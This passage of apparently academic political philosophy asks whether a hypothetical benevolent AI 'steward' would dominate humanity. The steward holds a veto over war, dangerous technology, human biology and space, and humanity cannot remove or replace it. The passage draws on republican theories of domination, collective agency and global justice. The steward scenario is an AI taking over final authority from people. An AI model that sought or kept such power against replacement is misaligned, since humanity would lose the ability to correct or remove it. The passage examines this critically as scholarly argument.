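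Lawyers noticed the problem first, in courts where several judges sit together. In 2002 List and Pettit considered voting procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each voter, treat all voters alike, and settle every question by the same method, looking only at the votes on that question. They proved that no such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like the assembly's. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to let some of its conclusions differ from the vote on them.

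Pettit suggests that the assembly might proceed by straw votes. It votes on each question, checks the result against what it already holds and, if they conflict, votes again on what to give up. Here it could reverse its finding that the therapy is safe, abandon the rule, or permit a therapy that most of its members would have refused. Pettit calls this process "collectivizing reason", and Gädeke adopts the term. Voter A can make up her own mind about the therapy, but she must decide with the other members which of the assembly's commitments to give up.

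When the assembly discovers that its commitments conflict, a steward with the last word on human biology could decide which of them stands. It would not need to change anybody's opinion or discount anybody's vote. The three voters would believe and live as they did before, but the steward would have turned their separate opinions into a decision for them. On Gädeke's answer to the demand for a victim, the steward dominates individual human beings in their capacity to reason and decide together, not in their separate lives.

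The dilemma supports only part of this answer. It shows that power over a group's judgment is different from power over its members' judgments, so an agent could have the first without the second. It does not show that such power is bad, which Gädeke argues separately, or that humanity as a whole reasons together as an assembly does.

### Why it might be a separate wrong

Gädeke starts from three harms of dominating a single person. The victims have fewer choices. They cannot plan with confidence, and may become servile to avoid trouble. They also lose standing, because nobody has to take what they say seriously. She finds a counterpart to each harm in groups. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony and a country can choose to introduce free health care, but no player or citizen can choose either alone. A government that depends on powerful outsiders may drop its health plan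 and cut spending before anyone tells it to. And when the members of a group speak as a body, outsiders may be free to ignore them.

The steward clearly takes away choices, namely the final decision on the five reserved matters. The point about planning applies much less to it. Gädeke has in mind nurses whose careers depend on a country's health policy, or chronically ill people who rely on a public service that an outsider could force the state to cut. But a kind and competent steward might be easier to plan around than a parliament that changes policy after every election.

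Her argument is strongest on standing. The steward reads humanity's petitions and usually agrees with them, but once it has decided, people cannot insist on an answer or on anything else. Pettit's 2016 test for this kind of standing is that a people is free in its dealings with others if its representatives can talk straight to them, without adopting either "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" or the tones of a master. Humanity's delegates could speak bluntly to a kind steward without suffering for it, but they would still be asking for permission.

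Gädeke argues by analogy from individuals to groups. If choice, reliable plans and equal standing matter in what people do alone, she argues, there is reason to think that they also matter in what people can only do together. That seems right, but how much they matter must depend on the group. A rich patron with a veto over an orchestra's programme dominates the players, in her sense, but hardly anyone would call this a serious injustice. The players can resign and form another orchestra, and they stand to lose only a concert. Nobody can leave the steward's jurisdiction, and the matters reserved to it include whether there will be wars. If collective domination is a wrong of its own, it can be anything from trivial to grave, and the steward's domination of humanity would be near the grave end.

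### Inferiority in place of domination

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that republicans have misunderstood why people object to having masters. He thinks people object to inferiority, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains Kolodny's reasoning with an imagined ideal state that gives its subjects everything anyone owes them, and uses force only as a private person might rightly use it in defence. Nobody could complain of being badly off, or of an assault on their body or property. Yet most people feel that even this state would need some justification. Kolodny thinks this is because some of the people in it would have power and authority over the rest.

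Kolodny does not object to every hierarchy. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, mentions flight attendants, who can give passengers orders only during a flight, and teachers, who can tell students to do only certain things. Kolodny says that such limits "temper" an inequality, and so does being able to walk away from it. A state is much harder to leave, so he looks for other tempering conditions. For example, its officials should have no more discretion than their jobs require, and everyone subject to them should have an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

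Kolodny and the republicans disagree about the gentle giant, a case Icardi takes from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. The giant could overpower a whole community whenever he liked, but he has no wish to, and goes to live alone on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that he dominates the community. Kolodny's view implies that nobody there is the giant's inferior, because inferiority requires an actual relationship and the giant has withdrawn from theirs. The steward remains involved with people by hearing their petitions and overruling their votes, so Kolodny could not dismiss its case for the same reason.

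Kolodny has another reason, however. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can rank above or below one another, and that it would be "a kind of category mistake" to think that someone could be inferior to a collective body. People can still complain about the state, because its officials are other people. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), a set of replies to critics, adds that even if groups could have claims of their own, only natural individuals would have claims against inferiority.

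Applying this to an AI ruler takes a short inference. The steward is not a natural person, so nobody can rank below it. If no company or government directs it, no people rule through it either. It also has the same power over everyone, so it sets no human being above another. On Kolodny's view, then, nobody would be inferior under the steward, and it might even be preferable to human government, because presidents and generals would no longer decide on war. Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) makes a similar case for automated decisions in government, arguing that people who value the absence of human domination and hierarchy have strong reasons to replace officials' discretion with automated systems. But it concerns systems that do the work of officials within a government, whereas a steward that can overrule governments would replace some human superiors with itself.

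Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superiors, but the steward might count as one too. Ranking a person below a ministry sounds odd partly because nobody can meet a ministry, whereas people could talk with the steward and might hope for its approval. Kolodny says that the weaker party's submission, which includes gratitude to a powerful person for using power gently, can be enough to make a relationship one of inferiority. People might well feel grateful to a kind steward. Either that gratitude is a mistake, like thanking the sea for staying calm, or Kolodny's restriction to natural persons looks too narrow. The steward could also create inferiority among human beings. If it listened to some people's petitions more than others', the favoured ones would have more power over world affairs than their neighbours, and Kolodny would count that as a hierarchy.

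### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

Pettit agrees that a person cannot rank below a collective, but he denies that rank is the main complaint. He argues that "master" and "despot" mean someone with power over others, and that people who have a master object above all to being at his mercy. Their low rank results from everybody knowing about his power.

Pettit illustrates the difference with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Suppose Torvald wished her only good and regretted having the power. As Pettit reads Kolodny, this would end Nora's subordination, because subordination depends on how the two of them think and act. On this reading, Nora could also end it by refusing to submit, and might be to blame if she didn't. Pettit thinks Nora remains under Torvald's power until the law changes, because he could still have a change of heart.

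This reply works well for Nora but less well for humanity under the limited steward. Torvald's power over Nora's money, movements and home life affects her basic liberties. The limited steward has no such power over anyone, so someone could agree with Pettit about the marriage and still doubt that people under the steward have lost anything comparable.

Kolodny's theory threatens Gädeke's more directly. Icardi defended Gädeke against Kolodny by pointing out that her later work counts power as domination only if the structure of society supports it. On this view, a mugger does not dominate someone merely by happening to catch them alone in a park. Kolodny answered that this turns her theory into one about status, which is his own subject. If he is right, humanity could not have a lower standing than the steward, because the two cannot be ranked, and Gädeke would lose her best argument.

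But the standing she has in mind is a voice that others must reckon with, not rank. Kolodny separates the two when he remarks that a learned slave might be well worth listening to and still be socially inferior. It seems equally possible for people to lack a voice that counts without ranking below anybody, for instance when they deal with a system that never has to answer them. Gädeke's objection to the steward therefore holds even if the steward is nobody's superior.

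### If nobody notices

On Pettit's reading, Kolodny holds that inferiority has to register with the people involved. Republicans, by contrast, think people can be dominated without noticing it. According to *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race, gender and republican domination, a slave "blissfully ignorant" of his servitude is still unfree. Pettit adds that people who learn they were once unknowingly in someone else's power will recognise that they were badly placed at the time, even if nothing came of it.

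Normative individualism, the view that only individuals matter, is compatible with the idea that something can be bad for a person who never feels it. Many people think that a husband whose wife deceives him for forty years is worse off for it, even if he dies happy. Someone who holds that only experiences count will say that an unnoticed AI steward harms nobody, but will have to say the same about the enslavement of a slave who doesn't know he is enslaved.

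People might fail to notice the steward in two ways, which involve different losses. If it worked in secret, they would be wrong about their own achievements, believing that they had made peace when the steward had made it for them. Such deception is itself interference, so a secret steward would be doing more than standing by.

In the original case, however, everyone knows about the steward. Suppose they have stopped minding it. They are not wrong about anything, and they get the peace they want, but they have no way to act on a change of heart. Their children might come to think that humans should decide these matters for themselves, and they could say so freely but do nothing about it. The parents' contentment cannot make up for this, because the children do not share it.

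That identifies who loses something, but what they lose must also be valuable. In his replies, Kolodny doubts that belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable. Three debates about benign outside rule, over annexation, invasion and colonialism, bear on whether he is right.

### Annexers, invaders and colonisers

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political theorist Anna Stilz asked why European empires had to give up their colonies rather than start governing them well. The answer she prefers is that colonial subjects could not affirm the institutions that ruled them as their own. Two other answers are that the empires governed badly and that colonial subjects had no vote. But an empire could have met the first objection by reforming, and the second by giving its subjects seats in its own parliament, where the home country would outvote them. Stilz has also discussed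 the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945. The Allies were entitled to remove the Nazi regime, but any of them that kept its zone for good would have wronged the Germans who lived there, even if it ruled them justly.

The interest Stilz describes belongs to individuals, and it does not shrink as the electorate grows. Someone can regard a country's institutions as partly their own without ever casting a deciding vote. But her argument against the steward depends on what people think of it. If many people had reasonable objections to the steward, it would wrong them even if it decided well. If nearly everyone had considered the arrangement and endorsed it, her objection would mostly disappear, while Pettit's would be as strong as before, because people can endorse a power that they do not control. The children who change their minds are the hard case for Stilz, because the steward begins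 to wrong them when they stop affirming it, even though its power over them has not grown.

David Rodin raised a similar problem about war in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). He objected to the common argument that a country may fight an invader for the same reason that a person may fight off a murderer. In a bloodless invasion, the invaders want to take over the government and will kill nobody unless somebody resists. If a country's right to defend itself were only the sum of its citizens' rights to defend their lives, it is hard to see how the citizens could have a right to start shooting. Rodin did not think that appealing to the value of a nation's common life solved the problem either, and he ended up sceptical of the traditional right of national defence.

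Rodin was asking what people may kill for, and they can suffer a wrong that they may not kill to prevent. A householder, for example, has a complaint against a trespasser but no right to shoot him. So Rodin's scepticism doesn't count in the steward's favour, even though the steward resembles a bloodless invader. The bloodless invasion also involves a threat, since everyone's life goes on as before only as long as they give in. The same could be true under the steward. If humanity ignored a veto and went ahead with a war, the steward might disable the weapons, or it might have to use force against people. In the second case, its subjects would live under a threat of physical force as well as losing a share in a decision, and it would be much harder to believe that nobody's life had changed.

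In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi asks what would be wrong with colonialism without its cruelty and theft of land. She answers that colonisers forced other peoples into a political association and denied them equal and reciprocal terms within it. The steward's terms are clearly unequal, since it can overrule humanity and humanity cannot replace it, but it is less clear that an AI can owe anyone equal terms. Ypi's objection applies more easily to whoever installed the steward. If a company or a government had imposed it on everyone else, the wrong would be a familiar one between human beings. If all the world's peoples had set it up together on equal terms, the objection would have to come from later generations, who had no part in the agreement.

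In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Laura Valentini questioned whether Ypi had found a wrong peculiar to colonialism. Part of the difficulty comes from normative individualism, the view that groups matter only through their members. Anyone who holds this view must explain why unequal terms between groups wrong any person. For example, a farmer whose king never consulted her might come under a colonial governor who does not consult her either. The governor has treated her king as an inferior, but it is not obvious that he has taken anything from her.

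Most people alive today have had about as much influence on war and peace as the farmer had on her king. A citizen of a well-run democracy would lose some real, if shared, control to the steward, while the subject of a dictator would mostly exchange a bad master for a kinder one. Gädeke would answer that both, like the farmer, also lose their constitutive power. That is true of the steward's subjects only if humans are, or could become, a people able to govern the world together.

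## Whether humanity is a people that can be dominated

The claim that a steward dominates humanity can mean two things. On the many-peoples reading, it dominates the French, the Kenyans and every other people, each in its own affairs, and "humanity" is shorthand for all of them. On the one-people reading, humanity is itself a people, which the steward dominates as a foreign power might dominate a country. The many-peoples reading is easier to defend, because everyone agrees that the French are a people and few would call humanity one. But it explains only part of the complaint against the steward.

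Pettit argues that a people, like a person, can claim protection only in choices that all others could make at the same time, which he calls its sovereign liberties. These do not include attacking other peoples (except perhaps in retaliation), or unilaterally exploiting a shared resource such as fish stocks or adding to a shared harm such as climate change. By the same reasoning, a steward that stops a country from invading its neighbour, or from claiming Mars for itself, takes away nothing that country was entitled to.

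But the steward also decides which rules should bind everyone, and no single people ever had the right to decide that:

| Reserved matter | What one people could decide alone | What only everyone together could decide |
|---|---|---|
| War and peace | Whether to defend itself | Whether the world disarms |
| Dangerous technologies | What its laboratories may build, if any accident would stay within its borders | What nobody anywhere may build |
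| Human biology | Which treatments its clinics may offer | Whether to allow changes that could spread through the species |
| Settlement of space | Very little | Who may settle other planets, and on what terms |
| The steward's replacement | Nothing | Whether to keep the steward, and what should follow it |

The many-peoples reading can explain complaints about the middle column, but the right-hand column seems to need the one-people reading. No country can bring a world treaty into force alone, so a steward that vetoes one takes that choice from a group larger than any country. This answers the objection that countries make treaties without becoming one people, and that each can therefore complain separately that the veto spoils its treaties. The larger group's members might be governments or human beings, and the difference matters to people living under a dictator, who have no say in what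 he signs.

### Peoples with and without a state

Pettit defines a people as the individuals whom a state rules by force within a territory and for whom it claims to speak and act. Every state has a people in this sense, and every people needs a state, though the state can be as simple as a tribal authority. The members of a people need not share a language, culture or ancestry.

On this definition, humanity does not seem to be a people today, since no state rules everyone. Pettit doubts that one will. A government that gave up its territory would only leave it for another to seize, so each government has reason to keep ruling, and he thinks it very unlikely that all of them would step down together. He leaves open whether a world state would be better for freedom. He does not require a people to share a culture, so on his account humanity's size and variety do not stop it from being a people,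 and it lacks only a state.

Gädeke points out that Pettit is less strict elsewhere, where he grants that a dictator's subjects are at least potentially a people because they could in principle set up a government that represents them. She develops this into a weaker condition: a population is a potential group agent if its members share an institution that is itself a group agent but does not yet give all of them a part in its decisions. A dictator's subjects meet this condition because they live under a state that acts as a unit and that they cannot simply leave, whereas strangers waiting in an airport have no common institution to take over.

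Such a population still has constitutive power over the institutions that govern it. To show how an outsider can remove this power, Gädeke imagines a small country with a brutal dictator and a far stronger neighbour. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set up what they hope will be a free state. But the neighbour is as strong as ever, so the new state can carry out its plans only while the neighbour likes them or does not care. After the revolution, the country's people still lack full constitutive power, as they did under the dictator.

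Her other example is a country that urgently needs a loan and may have to let its lenders reshape its institutions. The citizens can protest, but they cannot take control of the lenders, who are outside the institutions that the citizens share.

Humanity probably does not meet even Gädeke's condition today. The United Nations is the closest thing humanity has to a shared institution, and it makes some decisions as a unit. But its members are states, and it governs hardly anyone directly, so taking it over would give human beings little control over their common affairs.

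### Whether humanity could act together

*Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) does not require a demos, a people that can govern itself democratically, to have an existing institution. The first question is who should belong to it. Some theorists would include everyone whom a decision affects, and others only those who share an identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi prefer the first answer for global issues, which makes all of humanity a candidate. The second question is whether the candidates could function as a demos, meaning that someone could organise them democratically into an agent resembling a state. A group passes this test if nothing in its own nature prevents such an agent from existing, even if other obstacles do. The population of Yugoslavia failed the test as the country fell apart. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the population of Europe is closer to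 passing it than it was a century ago.

On one proposal, a group must meet two practical conditions to count as a people that can be dominated. The first is external coherence, which means that a democratic standard, such as majority rule, yields a consistent account of what the group wants. The second is internal cohesion, which means that the members can accept and carry out common decisions. Members can disagree about what to decide, but they need to think about the question in similar terms and may have to agree on a few fundamentals, such as basic rights.

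Their test case is the negotiation in the 1990s over the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Governments fell into three camps. Some wanted a strong, independent court, others wanted the UN Security Council to control it, and others wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred the rest of each camp's ranking from its arguments:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
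|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a strong court | Strong | Under the Council | Weak |
| Supporters of Council control | Under the Council | Weak | Strong |
| Defenders of national sovereignty | Weak | Strong | Under the Council |

If no camp has a majority, any two can outvote the third. Different majorities then prefer a strong court to a court under the Council, a court under the Council to a weak court, and a weak court to a strong court, so there is no consistent answer to what the world wanted.

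Cycles like this cannot arise if everyone places the options on the same scale, has a favourite, and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved that the middle voter's favourite then cannot lose a majority vote to any other option. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore suggest measuring cohesion by the largest share of a group whose rankings fit one scale. Any two of the three camps fit one scale but all three do not, so camps of equal size would score two-thirds.

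The measure is crude, as they admit. If one camp grew to 52 per cent and the other two shrank to 24 per cent each, the cycle would disappear and the score would rise to 0.76, even though nobody had changed their mind.

List and Koenig-Archibugi conclude that humanity could become a demos, or a people, on at least some issues. They cite the treaty creating a strong International Criminal Court, which 120 governments voted for in July 1998, with 7 against and 21 abstaining. They give much of the credit for this result to years of discussion, in which hundreds of campaigning groups took part and many undecided governments came to support the court.

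This is weak evidence about humanity because it equates governments' positions with their populations' opinions and gives each state one vote. The United States, China and India, which together have about two-fifths of the world's people, never joined the court. The example is stronger evidence that a three-way split between governments can end without anyone imposing a solution.

On this account a group can be a demos for some issues and not for others, so humanity might qualify on some of the steward's five matters and fail on the rest. Human biology looks difficult, since people disagree about whether it is a question of health, fairness or what God permits. Whether to keep the steward looks much easier, because a choice between two options cannot produce a cycle, and one option will have a majority unless there is a tie. Cycles could return when people had to choose what should replace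 it.

### Outsiders, debate and loyalty

Some philosophers hold that humanity could never be a people, because a group can think of itself as "us" only by contrast with "them", and nobody is outside humanity. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, traces this view to two claims about individuals. Hegel held that people become aware of themselves as selves only when another self recognises them, and Charles Taylor holds that a sense of self develops through dialogue. Abizadeh replies that what is true of each member of a group need not be true of the group. Even if everyone needs recognition from somebody else, the members of a group can give it to one another.

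Abizadeh also answers the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that politics depends on having an enemy. Abizadeh thinks Schmitt confused two kinds of sovereignty, final authority within a territory and independence from powers outside it. A world government would have the first kind even if there were no outside powers. This shows only that a global identity is possible in principle, and Abizadeh allows that it may face many obstacles in practice. If a people does need an outsider, the steward might be the first one humanity has had.

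The practical obstacles to treating humanity as a people are harder to dismiss. Will Kymlicka argues that people form a community only if they care about one another's fate and want to share it, and that being exposed to the same forces is not enough. Robert Keohane finds no world public with a sense of common destiny and a habit of discussing policy together. David Miller and Sarah Song think democracy depends on a degree of trust and shared principle that exists within some states but not across the world.

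Miglino (2023), in *L'idea di stato globale nella filosofia politica democratico-repubblicana*, considers the lack of a common sense of community the only republican argument that might succeed against a global state. He warns republicans that relying on it would bring them closer to nationalism than they usually suppose.

Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, accepts that humanity could not function as a demos now, even on a single issue. She imagines a world climate body that votes to hold polluters responsible, which obliges the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She thinks such a vote is almost unthinkable and that the United States would probably ignore it. But she denies that the obstacles are permanent. India and Canada are democracies despite deep differences of language and religion, and members of the European Parliament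 vote more by party than by country. Her examples are much smaller than the world, as she concedes, so they make a global demos less far-fetched but don't show that it is likely.

If the sceptics are right, humanity could not govern itself well today, but it may still be possible to dominate it. List and Koenig-Archibugi say that Iraqis were at first too divided to function as a demos after the American invasion of 2003. If only a working demos could be dominated, the occupying powers could not have dominated Iraqis as a people, and any occupier could escape the charge by keeping the population divided. List and Koenig-Archibugi did not design their test to determine who can be dominated. Gädeke's condition suits that purpose better, because even bitterly divided people can share an institution.

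### A people created by its master

Strangely, these definitions imply that the steward could create the people it dominates. Suppose the steward announces that it acts for all humanity, and enforces its five powers everywhere. It lacks the monopoly of force that states claim, but Pettit accepts quite rudimentary authorities as states. On his definition, humanity could then become a people on the day the steward took charge.

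Even more strangely, the result depends on the steward's announcement. A second steward with the same powers might say that it represents nobody and is only preventing disasters. Humanity would then have no claim to be a people under Pettit's definition, although everyone's position would be the same as under the first steward. A ruler should not be able to avoid a charge of domination by denying that it represents anyone.

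Gädeke's condition avoids this problem. Either steward would make decisions that bind everyone and have authority that nobody could opt out of, so either would give human beings an institution they could in principle take over. But if the steward were so powerful that nobody could ever take it over, humanity might seem to have no potential to govern itself, and so not to be a people. The complaint that the steward dominates humanity would then become weaker as the steward's control became more complete.

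We can avoid this problem by asking what people could do if the dominating power did not interfere. The people of Gädeke's small country are still a people even though their neighbour is too strong for them. List and Koenig-Archibugi's distinction between barriers that come from a group's nature and other barriers supports this approach. The steward's strength is not part of humanity's nature, so it does not show that human beings are unfit to decide things together.

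It is also not unusual for a people to owe its existence to whoever rules it. In 1914 Britain joined its northern and southern territories around the Niger into a single colony, Nigeria. Its inhabitants had never governed themselves as Nigerians, and they included people from the Sokoto Caliphate, the kingdom of Benin and many smaller societies. Within a few decades nationalists were demanding independence for Nigeria as a whole, and they won it in 1960. Having drawn Nigeria's borders did not give Britain a right to keep ruling it.

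In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Abizadeh criticises the assumption that a self-governing people with boundaries must exist before politics begins. Nigeria fits his criticism because its people was formed through politics, although the civil war that followed Biafra's attempt to secede in 1967 shows how fragile such a people can be.

Living under one authority may not be enough to make humanity a people, though. According to *A tale of two demoi*, a demos, or people, has two sides, one of which is how it looks to an outside observer who can picture it as a whole. A steward that counted everyone's votes and spoke in everyone's name would provide this outside view, but the other side would require humans to treat their common decisions as their own.

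Valentini considers a view, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that people come together in this way only by struggling against a despot. She replies that fear of war or shared economic grievances might unite them too. If the Nagel-inspired view is right, a kind steward might be worse than a cruel one in this respect, because it would put everyone under one authority without giving them a reason to unite against it.

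### Keeping states or replacing them

In the original case the steward leaves states in place, so French people have two complaints. The steward can overrule France about what French clinics offer, and it can overrule everyone, including the French, about space.

If a people cannot exist without a state, the French would cease to be a people once a steward abolished states. The steward would have wronged them by destroying their state, but it would no longer be dominating them as a people. Gädeke's condition gives the same result if the French no longer share any institution of their own.

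Only the reading that treats humanity as one people could then explain a lasting complaint, and that reading would be much easier to defend. A steward that ruled the whole earth by force and claimed to act for everyone would clearly be a state in Pettit's sense, with humanity as its people. Like Pettit's benevolent colonial government, it would have power over every part of its subjects' lives.

It is harder to show that humanity is one people under the limited steward, which acts as a government on some matters and leaves the rest to others. But federal governments do the same. The US federal government leaves most criminal law to the states, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that Americans are a people.

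### Nothing to lose

The most natural objection to treating humanity as one people is that humanity has never governed itself. No world electorate has chosen between war and peace, and hardly anyone alive today has had a say in how space is used. Someone might conclude that the steward takes nothing from humanity, because there was no collective self-government to lose.

Part of the objection rests on the word "lose". People can be dominated without ever having been free. Someone born into slavery has never lost their freedom, but they are still unfree. If the steward has uncontrolled power over what human beings decide together, it dominates them whether or not they have ever made such decisions.

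The objection does show that humanity would lose only the chance of self-rule, whereas the citizens of a conquered democracy lose self-rule itself. In Pettit's terms, self-rule is not yet possible *for* humanity, because humanity has not organised itself. It is only possible *that* humanity will do so. A power that people already hold matters to them even if they are unlikely to use it, but the value of a chance to gain one depends partly on how likely they are to gain it.

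Nobody knows how likely global democracy is. According to Valentini, the political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable and need not be sinister. She herself claims only that nobody has shown global democracy to be unattainable. If the chance was always tiny, the steward took little from the present generation by removing it. That would considerably weaken the complaint that humanity is dominated as one people, but not the French complaint about their clinics.

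Even a small chance of success includes the freedom to try, which the odds do not measure. Governments that negotiate for years over a climate treaty and fail have still made the attempt, and their successors can learn from it and try again. If the steward forbids the treaty, there is no attempt to learn from or improve on.

A kind steward might also make humanity more capable of governing itself. It would keep the peace and could hold worldwide votes, and people who no longer feared one another might come to trust each other. After a century, they might easily pass List and Koenig-Archibugi's test, which humanity today probably fails. The objection that humanity has nothing to lose would then be much weaker, because humanity could govern itself and only the steward would be stopping it.

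## Domination by a system and not by a foreign state

In every case so far, people could name who had final authority over them: a king, a colonial governor, the High Representative or the steward. But a country can also lose control of its affairs without anyone else taking control. Its government may keep corporate taxes low because its neighbours do, or relax its labour laws because factories would otherwise move abroad. The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni brought cases like these into republican thought. Such cases are relevant to AI because humanity might lose control of its affairs to many AI systems, none of them in charge.

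### Power that comes from the rules

*Republicanism and Global Justice* (Laborde, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of domination by the source of the dominating power. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) illustrates them with a gunman and a slave-owner. The gunman's domination of his victim is agent-relative because it rests on a personal attribute such as strength, wealth or intelligence. The slave-owner's is systemic because it rests mostly on established rules and customs. He can be weaker and less intelligent than his slaves, since courts and patrols will bring back anyone who runs away. The police can end the gunman's power by disarming him, but removing one slave-owner frees nobody if his slaves legally pass to another owner.

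Frank Lovett, another republican, doubts that the distinction is fundamental. He argues that if a state abolished slavery but a former owner was still strong enough to hold someone captive, their relationship would be much the same. He therefore thinks the law of slavery supports the owner's power but is not a separate source of it. The example shows that people can hold slaves without the law's help, as traffickers do today, but not that the law is never the source of an owner's power. An owner too weak to hold anyone by himself loses his power when slavery becomes illegal.

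Rules that last long enough can also shape what people want. *O ideal de soberania global em Philip Pettit* (Chiaretti, 2024) quotes Laborde's example of women in patriarchal societies who come to see themselves as naturally vulnerable and subordinate to men. There may be no need to threaten such a woman, because it does not occur to her that the arrangement could be different.

Laborde's international example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules, she argues, put poorer countries at a disadvantage for which no single agent is responsible. A dispute over cotton shows how that can happen. Brazil and four West African countries, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, complained that American subsidies to cotton growers were pushing down the world price. Brazil took the case to the WTO and won. The WTO enforces its rulings by letting the winner retaliate with trade sanctions, and Brazil's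 market was large enough to make that threat effective. The United States agreed in 2010 to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year, and in 2014 it settled for a further $300 million. The West African countries depended far more on cotton, but sanctions from a market as small as Chad's would have had little effect on American exporters. The retaliation rule is the same for every member, yet it can put poorer countries at a disadvantage without anyone having designed it to do so.

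In *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, Enroth quotes Laborde as saying that, for global justice, republicans have "strong reasons both for lifting people out of absolute poverty" and for reducing large inequalities by "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states". The first demand concerns basic capabilities, since people who are healthy, fed and educated are better able to refuse a bad bargain, and the second concerns who makes the rules. Neither requires equal incomes across the world, but together they go further than Pettit does. According to Chiaretti, Pettit accepts that rich states should help to relieve poverty and oppression abroad, but rejects a "Robin Hood" role in which a state taxes its citizens, without their democratic agreement, for the benefit of other peoples.

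Laborde and Pettit also disagree about badly governed states. Pettit thinks these states cannot object to outside interference as free states can. Laborde replies that the global order may have helped to cause the bad government. For example, a dictator might stay in power by selling oil to foreign companies and buying weapons with the proceeds. His subjects are then dominated both by their own state and by the arrangements that sustain it, and outsiders who profit from those arrangements have a weaker case for interfering.

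### How competition binds a state

Laborde and Ronzoni (2016), in *What is a Free State?*, ask how far globalisation undermines the freedom of states. According to Varda and Anđelković's (2024) summary of their answer in *The Great Invigilator*, states have always been able to dominate one another, most obviously by conquest. With global markets, multinational companies can also get governments to change their policies, and the international organisations meant to manage globalisation often increase the power of strong states over weak ones. These powers also combine. A company may press its home government to seek favourable rules from an international organisation, and it is then hard to tell who is dominating whom.

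Laborde and Ronzoni argue that three kinds of unfreedom, which other theories treat separately, are connected. Global competition for investment weakens governments, stronger states and companies can exploit this weakness, and a weak government cannot protect its citizens from one another. Laborde and Ronzoni still give states a central place because they think people need a free state to be free themselves, but they are very critical of the current international order.

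Tax competition shows how a state can lose control without a threat from anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in each of two countries make $100 billion in profit a year. Of this, $60 billion has to stay where it is. Companies can report the other $40 billion in whichever country taxes it less, and they leave it at home if the rates are equal. Each government can tax profits at 30 or 25 per cent. Their revenues, in billions of dollars, are:

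| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 30% | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets 18, B gets 35 |
| A taxes at 25% | A gets 35, B gets 18 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

If B stays at 30 per cent, A gains $5 billion by cutting its rate. If B cuts, A gets $25 billion by cutting too and only $18 billion by holding out. A does better to cut in either case, and so does B. Both therefore end up with $25 billion, $5 billion less than if neither had cut, and neither has drawn any profit away from the other. If each government then dismisses its labour inspectors to save money, employees will be more at the mercy of their employers, even though both parliaments voted freely at every stage.

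Actual tax rates have moved in the same direction. The average company tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 23 per cent two decades later, probably in part because of competition.

In *Two conceptions of state sovereignty and their implications for global institutional design*, Ronzoni (2012) distinguishes negative sovereignty, the absence of outside interference, from positive sovereignty, a state's capacity to solve its own problems and make meaningful choices about national issues. The two countries still have negative sovereignty, since nobody gives them orders, but they have less positive sovereignty than before. Ronzoni concludes that, as things stand, states can recover positive sovereignty only through supranational institutions with limited but significant sovereign powers. A body able to enforce a common rate of 30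 per cent would give each of the two countries $5 billion more to spend as its voters liked.

Governments tried something similar in 2021, when more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies. In June 2025, after the US Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American-owned companies from the main rules. The United States was powerful enough to escape part of a remedy for systemic domination, which supports Laborde's view that justice requires limits on strong states as well as fairer rules.

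Varda and Anđelković argue that states never freely chose to join the world market, so their agreement to join does not rule out domination by it. On their account, the market already controlled states through "invigilation", Pettit's term for the doorkeeper's kind of control, when they decided whether to join. Their example is Venezuela, which suffered sanctions for staying out. But particular governments impose sanctions, so the example shows domination by those governments more than by the market. The tax table better illustrates the point about consent, because each government chose to cut its rate without having chosen the conditions that made cutting its best option.

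Another reply is that people could stay free under a dominated state by governing themselves in smaller bodies, such as towns or regions. Varda and Anđelković rely on Pettit's argument that whoever dominates a free people's state also dominates its citizens. In practice, a town also has even less to bargain with than a country when a company threatens to leave.

### Whether anything dominates when nobody decides

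Pettit writes in a note to his 2016 article that domination "can exist only between agents", whether individual or corporate, so he does not think a market or a set of rules can dominate anyone. He uses "structural domination" only for life under structures that make it easier for some agents to dominate others, and adds that reformers will often need to tackle those structures first.

Pettit and Laborde therefore disagree less than they seem to. She claims that rules can give some agents power over others, and he accepts this. He denies only that rules could dominate people if no agent gained power from them. The cotton dispute does not test this denial, since the United States could have ended its subsidies at any time. The tax example is a better test. Neither country dominates the other, because each can hurt the other equally, and Blunt, following Pettit and Lovett, counts a relationship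 as dominating only if one side has more power. No company has made a threat either. If there is domination here, it must come from the arrangement itself.

The philosopher Amy Allen argues that Pettit's focus on agents leaves too much out. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, summarise her objection, which distinguishes four dimensions of domination:

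- arbitrary interference in someone's choices
- control of what institutions put on their agendas
- influence over what people take their interests to be
- the making of social positions, such as that of wife or servant, through which people understand themselves

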